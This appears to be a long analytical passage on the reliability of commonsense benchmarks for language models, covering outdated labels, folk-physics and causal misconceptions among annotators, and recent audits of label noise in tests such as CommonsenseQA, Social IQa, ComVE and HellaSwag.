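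Test writers can also state the period in the question. "A family wants to read after dark. What do they use?" has different answers in 1750 and today, but adding "in 1750" after "family" keeps the answer from changing. For norms and scientific beliefs, the question has to be about what people thought. The answer to "What did most Europeans in 1400 believe about the Sun's motion?" won't change, although the belief was false. But naming the period makes these questions test knowledge of history, just as naming a region turns a question about customs into one about cultural facts.

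Naming the year in the question may not get a model to answer correctly either. In Saha and colleagues' tests, it improved 20% to 44% of the predictions, depending on the model, and made a similar share worse. It helped most when opinion had changed a lot and the question named the older year.

*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, and its results depend heavily on the method. When it scored models by the probability they assigned to each possible answer, a model trained on text from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries did best. Models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than random guessing on some questions, because they assigned a higher probability to modern wording than to authentic wording. When models wrote their own answers, the recent model Kimi K3 scored 94% on the knowledge questions, compared with 23% for a version of the historical model trained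 to follow instructions. A benchmark meant to test knowledge of a named period should therefore avoid rewarding old-fashioned wording.

Researchers can also restrict the training text to one period. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model only on text from before 1913. Such a model can't mix later customs with those of that time, but it has much less text to learn from and would be little use for everyday questions today.

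Regular review is the only one of these remedies that keeps a test of present-day common sense current. RealTimeQA and FreshQA, two tests of factual knowledge, already receive regular updates. Makers of common sense tests could give each item a review date, with early dates for items about technology and manners, and late dates or none for items about basic physical facts, such as that a dropped hammer falls.

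Checking the answers again need not cost much, since even paying the original price for every question in CommonsenseQA would come to only about $4,000. The bigger problem is that scores from before and after a revision are no longer comparable. If one model scores 80% on the old key and another scores 82% on the new one, the difference could come from the models or from the labels. Benchmark makers can separate the two by keeping the old key and scoring the same models against both, but they need saved answers or continued access to the older models.

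## False causal beliefs that pass for common sense

Regular review will correct outdated labels, but reviewers won't catch a label that was wrong from the start if they share the mistake. Some of the clearest evidence of such mistakes comes from studies of how people think ordinary objects move.

### Beliefs about motion

For a study published in 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, showed 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths. The students had to draw where each ball would go once nothing made it curve. The answer is always a straight line, because a moving object changes direction only when a force acts on it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a news report on the study, gives the share of students who drew a curve instead:

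| Situation | Drew a curved path |
|---|---|
| A ball leaves a C-shaped tube | 33% |
| A ball leaves a spiral tube | 51% |
| A whirling ball comes off its string | 30% |

In interviews, some of these students explained that the tube or the string had given the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually wear off, so they were not simply guessing. Medieval scholars had a similar theory, in which a moving body carries an "impetus" and keeps going until that impetus fades. A lack of teaching doesn't fully explain the students' mistakes, since 22 of them had taken physics at high school and another ten at college.

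If five such students voted on the spiral question, choosing between a curve and a straight line, the curve would become the gold label about 52% of the time. For the C-shaped tube, the curve would win 20% of the time. The spiral result is imprecise because the group was small. In later studies of the same kind, about 36% of the predicted paths were curved on average, and 49% among people who had never studied physics. So the belief is common, but in most groups only a minority hold it.

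Mistakes about falling objects can be even more common. In the magazine article *Intuitive Physics*, McCloskey (1983) reports asking students where a ball would land if someone dropped it while walking forward. The ball keeps its forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of the point where the walker let go. Only 45% of the students knew this, while 49% thought the ball would fall straight down and 6% thought it would move backward.

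Children don't necessarily outgrow the belief that a moving object falls straight down when it loses its support. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, asked children about a ball that rolled off a table and about the same ball dropped from a moving model train. The youngest children mostly thought it would fall straight down in both cases. Older children were more likely to know that the ball from the table would move forward as it fell, but they did no better than the younger ones on the ball from the train.

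The mistake may come from an accurate observation. A ball dropped by a walker stays beside the walker as it falls, so the walker sees it fall straight down. The error is to assume that it also falls straight down relative to the ground.

### Sugar, and arthritis in wet weather

Many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive. When Dekker and colleagues (2012) surveyed 242 British and Dutch teachers for *Neuromyths in Education*, more than half agreed that sugary snacks and drinks make children less attentive.

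Wolraich, Wilson and White (1995), in *The Effect of Sugar on Behavior or Cognition in Children*, combined 23 studies that compared sugar with an artificial sweetener. They accepted only studies in which the children, parents and research staff did not know which one each child had received. They could not distinguish sugar's average effect from zero in any of the 14 kinds of outcome they examined, such as observed behaviour and academic tests. They could not rule out a small effect, or an effect on some group of children. But these studies should have found an effect as large and obvious as the one parents describe.

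Expecting an effect can change what a parent sees. Hoover and Milich (1994) recruited 35 boys aged five to seven whose mothers considered them sensitive to sugar. Every boy received an artificial sweetener, but the researchers told half the mothers that their sons had been given a large dose of sugar. Those mothers rated their sons as more hyperactive than the other mothers did, and stayed closer to them while they played.

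The belief that arthritis hurts more in certain weather is a less clear-cut case. Redelmeier and Tversky (1996), in *On the belief that arthritis pain is related to the weather*, followed 18 patients for over a year and compared each patient's pain with the weather that patient blamed. They found no statistically significant association for any patient. They also showed 97 college students pairs of random sequences, and the students tended to see a relation between unrelated sequences.

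However, a study of 18 patients can only detect strong relationships. Someone who reports their pain twice a month for 15 months gives about 30 readings, and a correlation in that many readings has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. In a study of 2,658 people in the United Kingdom, Dixon and colleagues (2019) did find more pain on days that were humid, windy or low in air pressure, but the effect was modest. The worst combination of weather raised the odds of a painful day by about a fifth, so a person with a 5% chance of a painful day would instead have a chance of about 6%.

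So the weather belief may be partly true, though patients who are certain of it probably can't have learned it from their own experience. Few people could notice a change from 5% to 6% without keeping records. The experiment with the students is better evidence of error, because the researchers knew no relation existed in that case.

### Coincidence and memory

Psychologists call the perception of a cause where there is none an illusion of causality. To study it, Helena Matute and her colleagues at the University of Deusto in Spain often use an invented medicine. In *Illusions of causality at the heart of pseudoscience*, Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo (2011) showed volunteers the records of 100 fictitious patients, one after another. Of the patients, 80% recovered whether or not they took the medicine. One group of volunteers saw mostly patients who had taken it:

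| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 64 | 16 |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 |

The usual measure of whether a cause *C* makes a difference to an effect *E* is

Δ*P* = P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*).

In the records shown to one group, 64 of the 80 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 16 of the 20 who didn't take it. Δ*P*, the difference between these recovery rates, is 64/80 − 16/20, or zero, so the medicine is useless. A second group saw records in which only 20 patients had taken it, and Δ*P* was again zero. But the first group judged the medicine more effective than the second group did. The main difference between the two sets of records is how many patients both took the medicine and recovered, which was 64 in the first and 16 in the second. People seem to give too much weight to these cases and too little to the patients who recovered without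 the medicine.

Many home remedies produce figures like those in the table. People with colds usually take something, and nearly all of them get better. The surest way to find out whether a remedy works is to compare them with people who took nothing, but in a family with a favourite remedy, nearly everyone who catches a cold takes it.

The survey by Cui and colleagues lists several formulas for the strength of a cause. One, Δ*P*, gives the useless medicine a score of zero. Another, P(*E* | *C*), is the chance of the effect when the cause is present, and it gives the medicine 0.8. A program that used the second formula would make much the same mistake as the volunteers.

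Memory can add to the illusion even when a person has seen a fair sample. Suppose someone with arthritis had pain on 40% of both rainy and dry days over the last 100 days, 30 of which were rainy. She had pain on 12 rainy days and no pain on 18. If she remembers all 12 but forgets half of the 18, she will recall pain on 12 of 21 rainy days, or 57%. If she forgets dry days with and without pain at the same rate, she will still recall pain on 40% of them, so rain will seem to make pain more likely.

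Madey and Gilovich (1993) found this kind of selective recall using an invented diary, whose writer recorded her dreams and the events that followed. Readers remembered the dreams that seemed to come true better than those that didn't. Readers can notice a dream coming true when the matching event happens, but if no such event follows, there is no particular moment at which to notice the failure.

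### Explanations that fit either result

People also find causes by explaining a result after they know it. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated how easy this is in a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War. He listed six of its findings, with reasons why a reader might think them too obvious to need research. Among them were that:

- better-educated men had more psychological symptoms than less educated men, since intellectuals are supposedly less stable than the man in the street;
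- men from the countryside were in better spirits than men from cities, since they were used to hardship; and
- men from the South coped better with tropical heat than men from the North, since they were used to hot weather.

Lazarsfeld then revealed that the study had found the reverse. For example, less educated men had more symptoms. (The study had actually found no difference between Southerners and Northerners in how they coped with the heat.) If he had given the true results first, readers would have found those obvious too. They might have said that city men were in better spirits because they were used to crowds and to taking orders.

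Social Science Space's *The human paradox that is common sense* (2011) summarises an article by Duncan Watts, who later measured common sense with Mark Whiting. Watts argues that common sense can explain one kind of behaviour as easily as its opposite. That leads people to make poor predictions and to think that social science tells them only what they already knew.

Evidence favours a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If people can produce an equally convincing story for "rural men were happier" and for "city men were happier", then having a story doesn't favour either claim, though it may still make people more confident. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending judged it to be more likely than other readers did, even when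 it was false.

Lazarsfeld picked findings about large groups of people, for which plausible reasons exist on both sides, so his examples don't show that every commonsense explanation works equally well in reverse. It's much harder to explain why dropping a hammer on your toe would feel pleasant. A benchmark writer can roughly check a question about causes by swapping the gold label for its opposite and seeing whether that also sounds obvious. If it does, agreement among annotators is weak evidence that the label is true.

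### Error does not follow from variation

Cui and colleagues do not offer evidence of this kind for error-proneness, which they infer from the dependence of common sense on time and context. But whether a belief varies and whether it is false are separate questions, and examples exist of every combination:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Changed over time | People who need light after dark use candles (before electric light) | The Sun circles the Earth |
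| Lasted for centuries | A hammer dropped on a toe hurts | A moving object carries an impetus that wears off |

The belief in impetus survived from medieval scholars to college students in 1980, so an error doesn't have to come from change over time.

One problem is that "uncertainty" in the survey covers several different things, including missing details, such as the type of road that rain makes slippery, and exceptions, such as smokers who never get lung cancer. Missing details and exceptions make a causal belief less precise, while a false causal belief names a cause that has no effect on the outcome.

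When people disagree about a single fact, some of them must be wrong. If 60% of a town says that sugar makes children hyperactive and 40% says that it doesn't, at least 40% of the town is wrong. In general, when people split over a yes/no claim, the share who are wrong is at least the share in the smaller group. This minimum is zero when everyone agrees, but everyone could still be wrong. If people give different answers because they have different situations in mind, such as a stone floor and a carpet, their disagreement doesn't imply any error.

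A better version of the inference is that people often apply a belief that works in one setting to another where it doesn't, as when someone recommends exercise to a heart patient. This probably explains many false beliefs, including the one about balls dropped by walkers. But researchers have to find out by experiment how often this happens, and this explanation doesn't cover illusions that were never correct in any setting, such as the belief in the invented medicine.

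In their survey, Cui and colleagues define common sense as "widely accepted knowledge". They exclude the belief of someone who feels sleepy after drinking milk and concludes that the milk was the cause, because it rests on one individual's experience. If millions of people drew the same unsupported conclusion, it would meet their definition. The belief about sugar meets it in any community where most people hold it.

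### Where everyday judgment works

Most of people's causal beliefs must be better than these, since they stack plates and pour coffee with few accidents. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, discuss the best-known experiments in support of everyday physical judgment, by Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013). People looked at computer images of block towers and judged whether each would fall and in which direction. They also looked at tables of red and green blocks and judged whether more red or more green blocks would fall off if something struck the table.

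Battaglia and colleagues compared the answers with a computer model that works in roughly three steps:

1. It estimates the position of each block, with small random errors to represent the limits of human eyesight.
2. It uses Newton's laws to calculate what the blocks will do.
3. It repeats this many times with different random errors and reports how often each outcome occurs.

People's answers fitted this "noisy Newton" model well. If the model is right, many mistakes come from imprecise vision, and people's underlying knowledge of physics is sound. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that McCloskey's work led education researchers to focus on people's mistakes. Those studies can't show how often people are wrong overall, because psychologists looking for misconceptions choose problems people find difficult.

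Davis and Marcus reply that people do badly on other problems that involve the same physics. If a balance beam has three weights two steps to the left of the centre and two weights four steps to the right, all equal, it tips to the right, because weight times distance is greater on that side (2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2). People without training make systematic errors on such problems, and Davis and Marcus argue that imprecise vision can't account for them. A balance beam is a kind of block tower, and Battaglia and colleagues' method for generating random towers would occasionally build one. People also can't predict what a gyroscope will do, though the same laws govern it, and they can hardly believe its behaviour when they feel it in their hands.

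Noise in perception can explain a few errors, such as misjudging which of two colliding objects is heavier. But Davis and Marcus list many others, including errors about mirrors, wheels and bicycle gears, and think that noise can't explain most of them. People also make such mistakes in real situations. Davis and Marcus retell a story by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced scuba diver, who once jumped into a harbour carrying weight belts for three people. She knew that her own belt was just enough to offset the buoyancy of her diving suit. She sank at once and nearly drowned before she let go of the other two belts.

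People's accuracy also depends on how they have to answer. In one experiment that Davis and Marcus describe, people saw a swinging pendulum and were told its string would be cut. Many of their drawings of the weight's path were not even roughly right, but they were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch it. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports a similar result for the curved tube: people did better when they had to catch a real ball as it came out. Familiar materials can help too. People who expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a spiral tube will correctly predict that water leaves a coiled garden hose in a straight line.

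Another of their examples concerns two glasses of the same height, one narrow and one wide, filled with water to the same level. Which has to tip further before it pours? Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tipping them did much better. The water surface stays level as a glass tips, so a glass of radius *r* with an empty depth *d* above the water starts to pour at an angle θ where

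tan θ = *d* / *r*.

A narrow glass has to tip further than a wide one before it pours. If the liquid is 3 centimetres below the rim, a glass with a radius of 3 centimetres starts to pour at 45 degrees, and one with a radius of 5 centimetres at about 31 degrees.

Commonsense benchmarks mostly ask for answers in words and don't involve handling real objects. Their annotators are therefore more like the people who drew the pendulum's path than those who placed the bucket. A wrong label on such a question would show that people describe the event badly, but they might still handle the real event without difficulty.

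Everyday reasoning also relies on rules that need no detailed physics. Davis and Marcus give the example of shaking a closed box full of objects. Simulating every collision would be very hard, but anyone can infer that the objects will still be inside because the box is closed. Other rules are only approximate, such as the rule that coffee spilled in your office won't end up in someone else's. Such rules work well in the conditions where people learned them, and many false beliefs look like useful rules applied too widely. For example, the belief that a moving object needs a push to keep going works for furniture on a carpet but not for spacecraft. Similarly, people and animals tend to follow a curve as they leave a spiral path, which may be why people expect balls to do the same.

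A rule can also predict events well and still be wrong about their cause. Children often eat cake at birthday parties, and parties are noisy and exciting, so a parent who believes that cake makes children wild will often predict their behaviour correctly. The mistake shows only when the parent acts on the belief, by serving fruit at the next party and expecting the children to be calm. Successful prediction is therefore not enough to defend a commonsense belief about causes.

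### How false causes get into collections of knowledge

The makers of large knowledge collections could not test millions of causal links by experiment, so they gathered what people say. In the standard methods that Cui and colleagues describe for extracting causes from text, a program looks for connecting words such as "because" or "leads to", or for a causal verb between two noun phrases. "Sugar causes hyperactivity" fits the second pattern just as well as "Rain causes floods". A crude program that looks only for the word "causes" will also extract the link between sugar and hyperactivity from the sentence "There is no evidence that sugar causes hyperactivity".

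CauseNet, a collection of this type, contains more than 11 million causal links from web sources, including Wikipedia (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2020). Heindorf and colleagues estimate the precision of the extraction at 83%, which means that about 83 of every 100 links correctly represent a claim in the text. That figure doesn't measure how many of the claims are true. If one in ten of the correctly extracted claims were false, about 75 of every 100 links would be both correctly extracted and true. Heindorf and colleagues are careful to call the contents "claimed causal relations".

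Counting how often people make a claim doesn't solve the problem. People write about sugar and hyperactivity because they worry about it or disagree about it, while hardly anyone writes that a dropped hammer hurts. A popular error can therefore appear in more sentences than an obvious truth. CEQ, the formula that estimates causal strength from how often words occur together, has the same weakness and could give a common false belief a high score.

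ConceptNet, the source for CommonsenseQA, grew out of a project in which volunteers typed in everyday facts, and it later added material from dictionaries, online games and other databases. It weights each link by its sources, so a link that more contributors assert gets a higher weight. This helps filter out typing errors and private opinions, but it also gives high weights to false beliefs that many contributors share.

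Cui and colleagues rate manual annotation above automatic extraction for quality because people can recognise subtle causal relationships. Annotators can spot a badly extracted sentence, but one who believes that sugar makes children hyperactive will approve that link, and so will most of the colleagues who check the work.

A false link can then pass from a collection into a benchmark. Roughly one in six CommonsenseQA questions began with a ConceptNet link labelled as a cause. The workers who wrote and checked the questions could remove answers that seemed odd to them, but they had no reason to remove a false answer they believed. A benchmark maker could catch such errors by checking health and science links against published reviews before turning them into questions. The review of sugar by Wolraich and colleagues, for example, was available more than twenty years before CommonsenseQA. The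 maker would still have to decide whether the test should accept the true answer or the popular one.

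## What happens when benchmark answers are checked with new people

Published reviews can help settle some commonsense questions, such as whether sugar makes children hyperactive. Most questions, such as what people do after spilling food on the floor, have no such reviews, so they can only be checked by asking more people and comparing their answers with the gold labels. Several research teams have done this or something close to it since 2024. All found problems, but their headline figures range from about 1% to about 30%, mainly because they counted different things.

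Some disagreement about labels is noise, such as when an annotator misreads a question or clicks the wrong option. Some comes from ambiguous questions or real differences of belief. A label can also be wrong by chance, even if every annotator is careful and the question is clear.

### How far to trust five votes

In Whiting and Watts's survey, 12 of 21 raters (57%) agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Suppose that 57% of the whole population agrees, and a benchmark maker asks five people chosen at random. The probability that at least three of them reject the statement is

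10 × 0.43³ × 0.57² + 5 × 0.43⁴ × 0.57 + 0.43⁵ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such labels would contradict the majority view, although nobody made a mistake. If 90% of the population agrees, the share is less than 1% by the same formula.

| Share of the population that agrees | Label is wrong with 1 annotator | With 5 | With 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 43% | 37% | 24% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |
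| 90% | 10% | 0.9% | almost never |

"Wrong" here means only that the label differs from the majority view. Extra annotators help a lot when 70% or 80% of people agree. They help slowly when people are almost evenly split. If 57% of people hold the majority view, even a panel of 101 would miss it about 8% of the time.

A new panel is subject to the same chance errors as the old one. If 80% of people agree on an answer, two separate panels of five produce the same majority label 89% of the time. At 57% agreement, they match only 53% of the time. So when a new panel's majority disagrees with a gold label, the new vote may be the wrong one.

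### Rating the options one at a time

For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 ratings of how plausible the individual answers were to 250 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Social IQa has three options per question and CommonsenseQA has five, so if half the questions came from each test, each option got five ratings on average.

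On 56 questions (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the gold label. But when people saw each question with all its options and picked the best one, the majority choice matched the gold label more than 87% of the time, so it differed on at most 32 questions. On at least 24 of the 56, therefore, people favored another answer when they rated the options separately but chose the gold label when they compared them.

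The gap exists partly because a question can have several plausible answers. If Sam is hungry at noon, he may well look in the fridge and eat lunch. Someone who rates each answer separately can give both top marks, but someone who has to choose one will look for the answer that fits best.

Seeing the options together also helps people guess what the question writer meant. The CommonsenseQA question about catching water in an upright cup is puzzling by itself, but the list "waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble, mountain" suggests that the writer was thinking of falling water. The vote is therefore better for testing whether the answer key is usable, and the separate ratings are better for testing whether the answer is obvious without hints.

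Averages of a few ratings are also imprecise. Suppose the whole population would rate one option 4.3 on average and another 3.9 on a five-point scale, and that individual ratings of each have a standard deviation of 0.9. If two separate groups of five people each rate one of the options, the less plausible option will get the higher average about 24% of the time.

Palta and colleagues found that people agreed less about the best answer when the top two ratings were close together. When they read the questions where the ratings conflicted with the label, they found many that were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. Language models scored poorly on these questions, and their scores varied widely. A conflict between ratings and label is therefore a good reason to recheck a question, but 22.4% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

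### Two noise audits

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) takes its method from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book describes how professionals disagree about cases they should judge alike. For example, judges give different sentences for similar crimes.

The laboratory audit used TG-CSR, a test about four situations, including a camping trip and a dental cleaning. Six annotators, three PhD students and three researchers on the study, labelled 2,379 prompts. They spent 15 to 35 minutes on each set of 224 to 340 prompts, or less than ten seconds per prompt. *TG-CSR* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023) had used the most common label among these same six people as the gold label. The audit therefore measured how much the people behind the existing answer key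 disagreed, and did not test the key with new annotators.

In the second audit, Kejriwal and colleagues took 2,000 sentences from ComVE, a benchmark that pairs sentences such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple" and asks which is more plausible. They paid 244 workers on Mechanical Turk to mark single sentences as plausible or implausible, with five workers for each sentence. The workers never saw the pairs, so their task was harder than the one the labels were written for.

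The audits use several measures of noise. Count each "plausible" or "true" label as 1 and each "implausible" or "false" label as 0:

- Level noise is the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. It is high when some annotators say "plausible" much more often than others.
- Pattern noise, in its original form, is the standard deviation of the prompts' average labels.
- System noise is the standard deviation of all the labels together.

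They are related by

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + residual.

The original pattern noise measure is flawed because it can be above zero even when everyone agrees. If everyone labels the same 60 sentences plausible and the other 40 implausible, it comes to 0.49. Kejriwal and colleagues therefore added a modified version. They calculate the standard deviation of the labels for each prompt, then take the standard deviation of those figures.

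The modified version is zero when annotators agree on everything, but it is also zero when they disagree equally about everything:

| Votes of five annotators | Average disagreement per sentence | Modified pattern noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on every sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimous on half, 3–2 on the other half | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3–2 on every sentence | 0.49 | 0 |

It measures how unevenly disagreement is spread, not how much there is. Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread disagreement gives a low value, but say this disagreement would show up in the residual.

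The residual matters more than their discussion suggests. In the laboratory audit, level noise ranged from 0.02 to 0.16, modified pattern noise from 0.22 to 0.23, and the residual from 0.05 to 0.07. They conclude that pattern noise dominates, but the residual is already squared and the other two are not. For the multiple-choice questions about a holiday abroad, squaring gives 0.001 for level noise and 0.050 for modified pattern noise, compared with a residual of 0.063. With all three in squared units, the residual is the largest in seven of the eight sets of prompts.

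Their figures can also be used to estimate how often annotators disagree. Subtracting the squared original pattern noise from the squared system noise gives the average spread of labels within a prompt. That spread implies that two of the six annotators, picked at random, would give different labels to about 15% to 19% of the prompts. The crowd workers' votes imply a similar rate, 18%.

### What the crowd's votes show

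The ComVE votes can also help distinguish random slips from disagreement about particular sentences. Of the 10,000 labels, 1,005 went against the majority for their sentence. If workers had only made random slips, at a fixed rate of about 10%, the votes would have split roughly as in the third column of this table. The last two columns show the accuracy of OpenAI's ChatGPT on samples of 100 sentences of each kind, scored against the new majority and against the benchmark's own key.

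| Vote | Sentences | Expected from random slips | ChatGPT, new majority | ChatGPT, original key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,249 | 1,163 | 95% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 497 | 667 | 90% | 86% |
| 3–2 | 254 | 170 | 70% | 76% |

About 50% more sentences got 3–2 votes than random slips would produce, so something about those sentences divided people. A few careless workers can't easily explain the excess, because each worker received randomly selected sentences, which would have spread their mistakes evenly.

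Changing the answer key shifted ChatGPT's score by four points on the 4–1 sentences and by six points in the opposite direction on the 3–2 sentences. Weighted by how common each kind of sentence is, its overall score would be 90.6% on the new key and 90.4% on the old one. A stable total can therefore hide considerable changes in the scores for each kind of sentence, and the total might change more for another model that makes different mistakes.

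Kejriwal and colleagues also scored each annotator against the majority of the others, as if that person were an AI system. In the laboratory, people usually scored above 85%, with a margin of error of 3 to 5 points either way. For most crowd workers, the margins covered a range of about 15 points. The paper treats these margins as a sign of label noise, but nearly all of their width would remain if the key were perfect. Someone who gets 90% right on 300 questions has a margin of

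1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 3.4 points,

simply because 300 questions are a limited sample. With 60 questions, the smallest number the researchers plotted, the margin is 7.6 points either way, or a range of 15. Their warning against reading much into a lead of three points is sound, but these margins support it because the tests are short. The comparison of ChatGPT's scores on two keys is the better evidence about labels.

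### Nine tests and 117 people

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which calls for tests of human-like AI to use actual human answers, reports the lowest agreement. The researchers took 30 items from each of nine tests and recruited 117 people on Prolific. Participants rated how far they agreed with an option on a slider from 0 to 100, instead of picking an answer, and then rated their confidence on a second slider.

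The researchers then converted the slider positions back into answers. When each option had its own slider, the option with the highest slider counted as the person's choice. For yes/no questions, the answer depended on which side of 50 the slider was on. On average across the nine tests, people's answers matched the gold label 69.7% of the time.

| Test | What people judged | Options | Agreement with the gold label |
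|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | Which choice is more ethical | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| BigToM | What a character believes or will do | 2 | 82% |
| Irony identification | Whether a remark is ironic | 2 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | What follows in a world with strange rules | 2 | 73% |
| Dark humor detection | Whether a text is meant as a joke | 2 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | Whether an action is acceptable | 2 | 72% |
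| Social IQa | What happens in everyday social situations | 3 | 68% |
| Ambiguous story task | What is going on in an unclear situation | 4 | 53% |
| Social support | Whether a remark is supportive | 3 | 45% |

The 45% result for social support is low, but it is above chance. Ying and colleagues divided the slider into three nearly equal bands, for unsupportive, neutral and supportive, so random ratings would match the label about a third of the time. They describe the result as below chance because they put chance at 50%. The cutoffs between bands are also arbitrary, since a rating of 66 counts as neutral and 67 as supportive.

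Some labels in that test look wrong. For example, the gold label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but participants rated the statement 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

An average agreement of 70% could mean that 70% of people agreed with the label on every question, in which case the majority would support every label. It could also mean that everyone agreed with 70% of the labels and rejected the rest. The average alone therefore doesn't show that 30% of the labels are wrong. The researchers give examples of both split opinions and rejected labels, but they don't report for how many of the 270 items the majority rejected the label. That count would have been unreliable anyway, with only four people per item on the ambiguous stories and six on Social IQa.

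The sliders probably lowered some of the scores. On Social IQa, 68% is far below the 84% and 87% that Sap and colleagues reported for workers who picked one option. One item asks why Jan searched the house, given that she was scared a robber could be there. The gold label is that she "was afraid of criminals", but most participants also found "be safe" and "secure" very likely. A person who puts all three sliders near the top may miss the gold label by rating another option a few points higher. Like the separate ratings that Palta and colleagues collected, such ratings show that the other options are plausible, but not that people would choose them.

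### Reading the questions one by one

A vote shows that people disagree but not what is wrong with the question. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, looked for the faults directly in three tests of social reasoning. Two researchers read all 1,954 questions in the development set of Social IQa and judged 576 of them, or 29.5%, to be flawed:

| Kind of flaw | Questions | Examples |
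|---|---|---|
| Structural | 85 | Repeated options, broken grammar |
| Semantic | 361 | An action assigned to the wrong person, a question so vague that several answers fit |
| Pragmatic | 130 | Answers that no one would give in that situation |

A flawed question can still have the right label, so this figure isn't a rate of wrong labels either. The figure also depends on how strict the readers are. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents an automatic tool inspired by guidance on writing exam questions, reports at least two writing flaws in 96% of the CommonsenseQA questions it checked, but this doesn't mean that 96% of the answers are wrong.

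After Mousavi and colleagues removed the flawed questions, all five models they tested scored 7 to 12 points higher. They had used the models' answers to help find flaws. If the readers looked harder at questions that models missed, removing those questions would by itself raise the scores. The researchers don't take the rise as a sign of better reasoning. The scores changed again when they reworded the remaining questions but kept the meaning the same.

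In ToMi, another of the three tests, a computer program writes short stories in which characters move objects, and the model must say where the objects are or where a character thinks they are. Of 600 questions the researchers generated, 50 had labels that contradicted the story. The story determines the answer, so no survey is needed to show that these labels are wrong.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) examined HellaSwag, the test of how a short description continues. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, check all 10,042 questions in the validation set. Two sets of human annotations on a sample mostly supported its judgments. Gemini found a better answer than the one marked correct in only 1.1% of the questions, and more than one correct answer in 8.0%. These figures may be a little low, because the researchers told Gemini which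 answer was marked correct.

HellaSwag's bigger problem is its incorrect answer options. Gemini flagged 85% of the questions for having at least one that was absurd, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". A model can often reject these without reading the description they are meant to continue. When Chizhov and colleagues deleted the description, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same.

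One large model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, chose the right HellaSwag ending 84% of the time with the description and about 62% without it, while guessing would give 25%. The description therefore helped, but more than half of the model's advantage over guessing came from the endings alone. New annotators would approve nearly all of HellaSwag's labels, so an audit that only compared labels would miss this fault.

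### Carelessness, ambiguity and belief

Collecting more votes is not enough to show why annotators disagree. A careless annotator will usually give a different answer if asked again, and stating the missing detail will settle an ambiguity like the one about the wine glass. A disagreement caused by different beliefs should remain after both checks.

| Cause | A test that would reveal it | What the audits offer |
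|---|---|---|
| Careless label | Ask the same person again, or compare the label with the text | ToMi's labels contradict its own stories, but no audit asked people the same question twice |
| Ambiguous question | State the missing detail and ask again | Readers flagged vague questions, but no audit put a corrected version to new people |
| Difference of belief | See whether people still disagree after both checks | Some people gave opposite answers with high confidence |

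Participants' confidence is useful but limited evidence that they really disagree. Ying and colleagues found remarks that some participants confidently called ironic and others confidently called sincere, which is hard to explain by random clicking. But people can be just as confident about a question they have misread, and the researchers warn that a poorly worded task can produce the same spread of answers as a real difference in judgment.

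One sentence that divided the ComVE workers was "a dog plays volleyball". Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that people who own dogs and play sports may find it more plausible than others do. The disagreement could equally be about the word "plays", since two people might agree on everything a dog can do with a ball but disagree about whether that counts as playing volleyball. Asking workers whether a dog could learn to knock a ball over a net would help to tell these explanations apart.

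The audits can identify contested questions and some outright errors, but they mostly can't show how much of the remaining disagreement reflects real differences of belief. They also can't detect a mistake that the new people make too, such as believing that a ball keeps curving after it leaves a spiral tube.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious labels in a range of benchmarks, not only commonsense ones, and then checked them by hand. Some wrong labels were copied from older tests into newer ones, sometimes into many variants of the same question, because the makers of the newer tests treated the old labels as settled. It also found questions with no stable best answer. Such questions do limited harm in training data, where errors can average out over many examples, but in a test each one counts toward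 the score.

### What this does to small gaps between models

Suppose two models give the same answers to 990 questions on a 1,000-question yes/no test. On each of the other ten, 57% of people hold one view and 43% the other. Model A always gives the majority answer to these ten, and model B always gives the minority answer. If the answer key recorded the majority view of the whole population, A would lead by exactly one percentage point.

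If five random annotators decide each label instead, A's lead shrinks on average to about a quarter of a point. B comes out ahead 12% of the time, and the models tie 17% of the time. If 90% of people held the more popular view on those ten questions, A would get its full one-point lead 92% of the time and would almost never tie or fall behind.

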